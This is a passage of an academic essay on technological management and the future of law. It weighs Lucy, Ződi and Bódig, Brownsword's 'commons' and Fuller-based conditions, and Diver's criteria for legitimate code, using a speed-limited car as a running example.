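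Both pieces endorse applying general standards to people whom the law regards as equals. The review imagines citizens rediscovering the value of this practice, while the obituary describes forces that would destroy it before they did. The two pieces conflict as predictions and make most sense together as a warning. The review also contains a good argument against the obituary. If citizens can see what they are losing and press for simpler laws, the outcome depends on politics, and no theory of modern government can predict when it will happen.

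### The administrative state and the platforms

Lucy's obituary for law prompted Ződi and Bódig's 2025 article, although they say the article is not a response to his thesis. They call the prospect of technological management completely taking over regulation "premature at best". In their view, both Lucy and Brownsword tend to compare technological management with traditional law, such as crime, torts and contract, where courts judge conduct after the event. Modern states also make a great deal of another type of law, which resembles technological management much more closely.

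Ződi and Bódig use the term "compliance regulation" for rules that spell out the steps people must take. Under a general duty not to injure people carelessly, the owner of a building has to work out how to avoid doing so. Compliance regulation instead sets out what the owner must do, such as installing a fire alarm of a certain specification. Such rules are easy to turn into checklists and then into software, which regulators can make compulsory. Once the software prevents any deviation, regulators no longer need to impose the duty on the user. On this account, technological management is a late stage of ordinary regulation.

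The demand for such rules comes from what Ződi and Bódig call the administrative state, which takes responsibility for regulating broad areas of social life and builds a bureaucracy to do it. It began by protecting factory workers in the nineteenth century and later extended protection to investors, consumers, the environment and now users of online services. Voters keep asking for protection, but governments find it hard to pay for enforcement or to match the expertise of the industries they oversee, so automatic compliance is attractive. This account explains more than technical progress does, because it shows who wants the devices and why.

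Ződi and Bódig date the mass introduction of compliance rules to the 1960s and 1970s, about when the historians Lucy cites see the regulatory paradigm taking shape. They agree with Lucy that the change was large, and much of their dispute with him over law's death is about how to define law. Lucy defines law by abstract judgment, so he already sees rules written for specialists and enforced in advance as a departure from it. Ződi and Bódig define modern state law by the authority of the state, formal validity and a legal profession, all of which can persist while the rules change.

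Online platforms are the hardest case for both sides. Technological management is the normal means of control there, since software determines what users can post, see and buy. At the time of Ződi and Bódig's article, the EU's Digital Markets Act in practice covered 22 core services of six large companies. Regulators monitor such companies, negotiate with them and keep adjusting the rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints and give reasons for their decisions, but leaves them largely free to decide how far freedom of expression extends. Ződi and Bódig present all this as law adapting to new conditions. It also partly supports Lucy, because rules written for six companies are hardly general standards, and Ződi and Bódig themselves say that law is losing its general character in some areas. Lucy's claim that law is becoming less general therefore holds up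 better than his claim that it is dying.

They also point out that the state can still influence design, through property and commercial law for example, but admit that nothing guarantees public authorities will use these powers well. The British Parliament, for instance, has not used such powers to hold AI developers to account. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers of AI systems can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy them, and that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems".

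The claim that control without human designers is hypothetical is less convincing now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. However, companies still build and run the agents, and a legislature could hold those companies responsible.

### Brownsword's later position

Brownsword has at times come close to Lucy's view. In 2021, Brownsword and Somsen wrote in *Law, Innovation and Technology* that Law 3.0 could move both rules and humans away from the centre of law. *Law, authority, and respect* (Brownsword, 2022) describes three waves of disruption, which differ from his three mindsets. In the first, cyberspace and similar new spaces weaken the authority of national legal systems. In the second, technologies promise to govern better than humans with rules, so the choice is no longer only between kinds of rules. The third disrupts the concepts themselves, because it is unclear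 what it would mean to respect the authority of a law that no longer consists of rules made by humans. Ződi and Bódig report that he sees a scenario here in which technology is a "game-ender" for law, and they call this a softer version of Lucy's thesis.

In *Technology, Governance and Respect for the Law*, Brownsword (2023) concluded that government by machines would be not so much superior as radically different, and that questions about respect would be redundant under it. A golfer can resent the committee and still respect its rule, but has no occasion to respect a motor. This holds only if machines have taken over, because players can ask whether a committee's authority deserves respect as long as it chooses the boundary. Brownsword (2024) is more hesitant in *Technology, Humans, and Discontent with the Law*. He says people are right to look for something better than law, which is imperfect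 because humans run it, it relies on rules and communities disagree. But they may feel ambivalent when technology appears to perform better, and he makes no firm prediction about what they will choose.

Brownsword also qualified his classification in 2024, when he conceded that Law 3.0 is a "box" too. Döker reports that he now objects to Law 1.0 because that particular box has become inadequate. Lucy's example of the inventive courts directly challenges this claim, and Brownsword's concession does not resolve that challenge.

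By 2025 Brownsword's forecast was much closer to Ződi and Bódig's than to Lucy's. In *Five conversations* he accepts that either law or technology might overcome the other, but thinks continuing negotiation is more likely, with hybrids that work more or less well. He expects technological management to meet more obstacles in physical places than online, and he expects communities to set limits and keep arguing about them. One existing limit is the EU's restriction on decisions made solely by machines, which he thinks may last for some time given the bad experiences with automated government in the Netherlands and Australia.

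The article came out ten days before Ződi and Bódig's, so Brownsword could not respond to them in it. He cites both of Lucy's pieces in footnotes but doesn't argue with either. He does answer Seth Lazar, who had read him as treating government by laws as fundamental. Brownsword says he assumed this only for the sake of argument, and that his position is now very close to that of Lazar, who sees legality as one expression of deeper values about how power may be used.

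The article also describes a danger that the debate over replacement leaves out. Respect for law may decline just as new technologies give powerful tools to people who reject any form of government. Brownsword fears that neither rules nor design could then keep order.

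## Whether the commons and the rule of law can limit technological management

Brownsword expects law and technological management to continue side by side, so he needs a test for when regulators may use design. He thinks they usually answer such questions by balancing interests, and that this is not enough because nothing in the method shows why one balance is better than another. His example in *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021) is a report on prenatal testing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The Council weighed pregnant women's interest in making informed choices against the interests of disabled people and future children, and recommended a fairly restrictive approach. Brownsword finds this reasonable, but he would have said the same of a much more permissive recommendation.

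He therefore ranks the things regulators are responsible for and puts the commons first.

### The argument for the commons

Brownsword starts from the facts that humans have biological needs that most planets could not meet, and that they are capable of agency in roughly the modest sense that criminal law assumes. They can form projects and pursue them, alone or together. These projects often conflict, but pursuing or arguing about any of them requires certain conditions, which favour no project over another. A missionary and a casino owner may disagree about nearly everything, yet both need breathable air, some safety from assault and neighbours predictable enough to plan around. Anyone who values anything therefore has a reason to protect these conditions.

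Brownsword sorts the conditions that make up the commons into three groups. Human existence requires a working ecosystem, food, water, shelter, protection against disease and violence, and whatever treatment is available for the sick. Self-development and agency require enough self-esteem, trust and predictability for people to choose their own ends and form their own identity. Moral agency requires a setting in which people can work out what is right, taking account of others' interests as well as their own. Yeung had asked in the title of a 2011 essay whether regulators could use design "while avoiding Brave New World", and Brownsword can use the three groups to explain what is wrong with the world of Huxley's novel, where people survive but their agency is compromised.

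Brownsword ranks regulators' responsibilities in three tiers, and a higher responsibility always takes priority over a lower one. The first, which applies to every regulator, public or private, in every country, is to protect the commons. The second is to respect the values that make a community the kind of community it is. He expects, for example, that the British would be outraged if a trade deal opened National Health Service patient data to foreign developers. The third is to balance ordinary interests, such as those at stake in deciding how far internet companies should answer for what their users post. If a community has adopted human rights as its basic values, those rights act as trumps over ordinary interests, and the commons is a "super-trump" that overrides both.

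Brownsword's ranking is too strict if regulators take it literally, because even a slight risk to the commons would outweigh any benefit ranked below it. The ranking needs a threshold for how serious a risk must be, which his instruction to be cautious does not supply.

The argument also has a gap, because it shows that I have reason to protect the conditions of my own agency but not yours. A dictator needs clean air and reliable subordinates, but may do very well while the population has little chance to develop or think for itself. Brownsword closes the gap by saying that agents who "reason impartially" will see that everyone has a stake in the commons. That moral premise is plausible, but it goes beyond the claim that anyone who values anything must value the commons.

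### From moral community to the commons

Brownsword had earlier rested his case on moral community. Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, a book about when software may legitimately control conduct, describes this as a community built on public principles that its members can review. Members need chances to act on moral reasons, and Brownsword feared that technological management would make people less sensitive to them. If nobody could harm anybody, the concept of morality might disappear. He connected this with human dignity, which he understood as having one's capacity to choose recognised, having one's choices respected, and having a setting that supports those choices.

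This drew on the ethics of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, on which Brownsword and Deryck Beyleveld had built a theory of law in the 1980s. *Technology in the age of anxiety* (2009), a review of Brownsword's 2008 book on rights and technology, cites Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary, and so must claim a right to them. Because they can base this claim only on being an agent, he argued, consistency requires them to grant the same right to every other agent. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something does not entail having a right to it.

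The commons argument keeps Gewirth's starting point, the conditions that every agent needs, but does not depend on his derivation of rights. Brownsword appears to have changed the basis of his argument to gain this independence. He describes the commons as neutral between rights-based, utilitarian, communitarian and other moralities, and says that even a purely self-interested agent must give it priority. A government that rejects human rights would still have a reason to accept it. He also wanted to escape the assumption that every guiding principle is open to reasonable dispute. But Gewirth's step from an agent's own rights to the rights of others, if it works, binds even an egoist to respect other people. Without that step, Brownsword has to assume the impartiality that Gewirth tried to prove.

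Moral community remains, in a thinner form, as the third group of conditions. Regulators must leave people able to have a morality, but they need not promote any particular one.

### The red line and the practice of agency

Brownsword illustrates what this rules out with a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be. Brownsword concludes that they are not moral beings, because they depend too much on the laws to act well. His red line therefore applies to laws as well as machines, and to the overall effect of regulation more than to any single measure. A community may decide how far to rely on design according to its own values, but it may not design out wrongdoing in general.

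Lucy disputes much of Brownsword's history of law but supports him here. Lucy borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of an "exercise-concept", something that exists only when people exercise it, and compares agency to playing the piano, which people can get better or worse at and need to practise. If regulators turn to technological management automatically and often, people will have less room to practise their agency, and it may wither.

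Lucy's argument improves on the claim that every lost choice is a moral loss, because it explains why the golfer whose cart stops at the edge of the path has lost very little, while someone who met such devices all day might lose a great deal. But it is a psychological claim, and Lucy offers no evidence that people's judgment has declined where devices have replaced rules. Practice also varies in value. A driver may gain little from watching the speedometer, and might pay more attention to cyclists if there were no need to watch it.

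### A car that cannot speed

The criminologist Pat O'Malley, whom Brownsword quotes, describes control over a car's speed becoming stricter in much the same stages as the golf club's control over its carts. Drivers are first warned, then automatically reported to a central registry, and finally prevented from exceeding the limit by remote control of the brakes or accelerator.

Even if the strictest version of the speed-limited car would save many lives, ranking the commons first does not settle whether to require it, because the commons includes both physical safety and the freedom to act well or badly. Brownsword concedes in *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* that his scheme leaves conflicts within a tier unresolved. He had already warned in 2019 that an effective measure to protect human existence might damage the conditions for agency. He also allowed people to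 compromise one condition of the commons for the sake of a "more important" one, but did not say which are more important. In a footnote he adds that deciding whether a matter concerns existence or agency is not a high priority, provided that it concerns one of them, but the dispute over the speed-limited car is mostly about that decision.

One solution is to read "the conditions for human existence" narrowly, as whatever any human society needs in order to survive. Societies have survived many road deaths, so the speed limiter would then be a matter for ordinary balancing. It hardly threatens moral agency either, since drivers still decide whether to let a pedestrian cross, answer the phone or drive when tired. But later devices could each pass on the same reasoning, even if together they left people with few decisions to make. Regulators would have to judge their combined effect, and neither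 Brownsword nor Lucy explains how to measure it.

Brownsword's own list suggests a broader reading of the commons, because it includes protection against assault and access to available medical treatment. On that reading, road safety belongs in the top tier. Regulators could then use the commons to justify almost any device that saves lives, and the red line would protect choice only where little was at stake.

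In 2019 Brownsword suggested that a community might keep rules and human officials for the core of the criminal law, partly to preserve a zone for moral development. This conflicts with his 2006 compromise of designing out only the gravest threats. If the core includes violence, people could still choose whether to commit assault, while technology would prevent them from speeding. This protects the choices that matter most morally but leaves potential victims less protected.

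### Who decides what belongs to the commons

Brownsword accepts that identifying the conditions that belong to the commons will require judgment and cause controversy. He leaves open, for example, whether privacy is one of them. If people need privacy to develop and act as agents, no community can rationally bargain it away except to protect something more important in the commons. If privacy is an ordinary interest, a community may trade it for convenience as its habits change. The disagreement he hoped to put behind him will therefore return as an argument about classification between people who want different outcomes.

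Under what Brownsword calls a new coherentism, courts would check whether a measure fits the community's constitution and, above all, whether it is compatible with the commons. This is in tension with his view that courts have neither the mandate nor the resources to manage technological change. He could answer that reviewing a measure is easier than devising one, but a judge asked whether speed limiters damage the conditions for moral agency would need evidence about drivers and a theory of agency, and the parties would probably disagree about both.

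Brownsword also wants an independent body to examine new technologies before courts or legislators deal with them. He complains that in Britain, chance largely determines who considers a technology first. The usual model of good practice is the committee on assisted conception chaired by Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Parliament passed the resulting legislation in 1990, twelve years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation.

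### Fuller's principles applied to design

The commons sets only an outer limit. For everyday uses of design, Brownsword relies on a reworked rule of law, which he understands as a compact under which officials must keep within their authority and citizens should respect what officials do within it. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asked whether this compact and Lon Fuller's eight principles of legality could apply where technology replaces rules. Fuller wrote his principles for rules that people read and follow, so Brownsword tries to carry over their spirit. The table lists his adaptations, as Diver reports them, and what each could mean for a speed-limited car.

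| Fuller's principle | Brownsword's version for design | A speed-limited car |
|---|---|---|
| Rules are public | Regulators disclose that they plan to use design, and people can take part in the decision | Drivers can object before manufacturers fit the limiter |
| Rules apply to the future | Changes in design normally do so anyway, with little new risk of unfair penalties | A lower limit affects only later journeys |
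| Rules are possible to obey | The question becomes how to treat people who attempt what the system prevents | A driver presses the accelerator in vain |
| Rules are clear | People receive a clear signal that a device limits their conduct | The dashboard shows the limit in force |
| Rules are stable | Frequent changes should not confuse people into incurring penalties | The limit on a street does not vary without notice |
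| Rules do not conflict | The system allows or blocks an act consistently, and its errors count in the user's favour | An outdated map lets the car go too fast, and the driver can contest the fine |
| Officials apply rules as announced | The design matches the rule behind it | The limiter cuts in at the posted speed |
| Rules are general | Profiling could give each person a different rule | The car sets a separate maximum for each driver |

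In 2019 Brownsword proposed eight conditions for technological management. It must not damage the commons and must fit the community's basic values. An open and inclusive public debate about risks and benefits must precede the adoption of any package of measures. Regulators must then keep to the agreed limits, make clear who is responsible for failures, and restrict people no more than an equivalent rule would. They must not trick or trap people, and private users of technological management must accept public scrutiny under the same principles.

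The condition that technology must not restrict more than a rule would is the most demanding. If the law would excuse a driver who speeds to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, a speed limiter has to allow for it. Brownsword suggests that a community might insist on a human override for emergencies in driverless cars. Hildebrandt's accelerator, which becomes harder to push above the limit, would also let the driver speed in an emergency. But a driver who can override the limiter can also misuse the override, and the police would then have to investigate excuses again. If taken seriously, this condition turns many hard measures into soft ones that support a rule.

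The protection against traps is less convincing. Brownsword says that if people can normally assume that whatever the system lets them do is permitted, regulators should not punish them for relying on that assumption in good faith. This is fair to a driver whose car has the wrong map. But the assumption would be harmful as a general habit, because a car that prevents speeding can still let its driver tailgate. It would also encourage people to treat what is possible as permitted, which is the loss of moral judgment that the red line is supposed to prevent.

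### Diver on the making of code

Diver distinguishes a norm's output legitimacy, which concerns its effects in operation, from its input legitimacy, which concerns how it was made. He places Brownsword's earlier criteria under output legitimacy: respect for dignity through the preservation of choice, reciprocity between regulators and the people they regulate, and a "regulatory margin", a pause for public deliberation before a community shifts from rules to design. The label fits even though two of the three involve procedure, because Brownsword was mainly assessing what technological management does to people and whether regulators should use it at all. Diver welcomes this approach as policy but objects that it does not reach the people who write the code.

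Diver places Brownsword's later work on Fuller under input legitimacy but thinks it has a similar fault, since Brownsword separates the decision to use a device from the device itself. A legislature could authorise speed limiters after an exemplary debate, and a programmer could still build one that misreads temporary signs and keeps no record of its mistakes. The sound decision might give people false confidence in the product. Diver adds that it may be too late to change software once it is in use, and that its opacity can hide the harm.

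Diver's own criteria are affordances, a term from design theory for what an object enables someone to do. Users should be able to exercise choice, and they should have time before the code takes effect. They should be able to see who made it, what it is for and how it works, and to contest it in court, which requires the code to produce usable evidence. Its makers should be able to oversee and correct it. For the car, this could mean a log of each intervention, a named source for each speed limit and a way for the manufacturer to repair a faulty map. Diver also wants programmers' tools to build in such features from the start.

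The criticism fits the 2016 article better than the later conditions, because by 2019 Brownsword was discussing overrides and reversibility, which are properties of the device. Diver's criteria are also limited, because he intends them to apply to code whatever its purpose. They would improve each speed limiter, but a community would need something like the commons to judge whether it already had too many devices of this kind.

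### Enforcement against firms and states

Brownsword suggested that planned uses of technological management might go through a procedure like applying for planning permission. Diver finds this sensible for large public regulators but implausible for small companies making cheap digital products, since almost anyone can write code that controls what others do. Diver's alternative reaches more developers but, as he acknowledges, depends partly on their willingness to do the right thing.

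Lucy imagines a stronger arrangement in his review, which is written as if from the year 2061. In that future, some countries subject every bill to a "commons and rule of law audit" during a cooling-off period. Anyone planning a technological measure, public or private, has to disclose it in advance and submit to a similar audit, in some countries by an independent technology commission. This could work for car makers, which are few and already need approval for their models, but it would be much harder to apply to software that changes every week.

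The problem is worse between states. One country can damage the climate or the conditions for agency in another, so Brownsword thinks the commons may need new international laws and a dedicated agency. But he argues that while some states respect international law, superpowers largely make their own rules and can veto others' initiatives, and rogue states follow no rules. He adds that international bodies with several aims often put trade first, and even a body with a single aim could fall under the influence of those it was meant to control. He concludes that even the best institutional design will probably fail unless states already want to protect the commons, and calls the task "a battle for hearts and minds".
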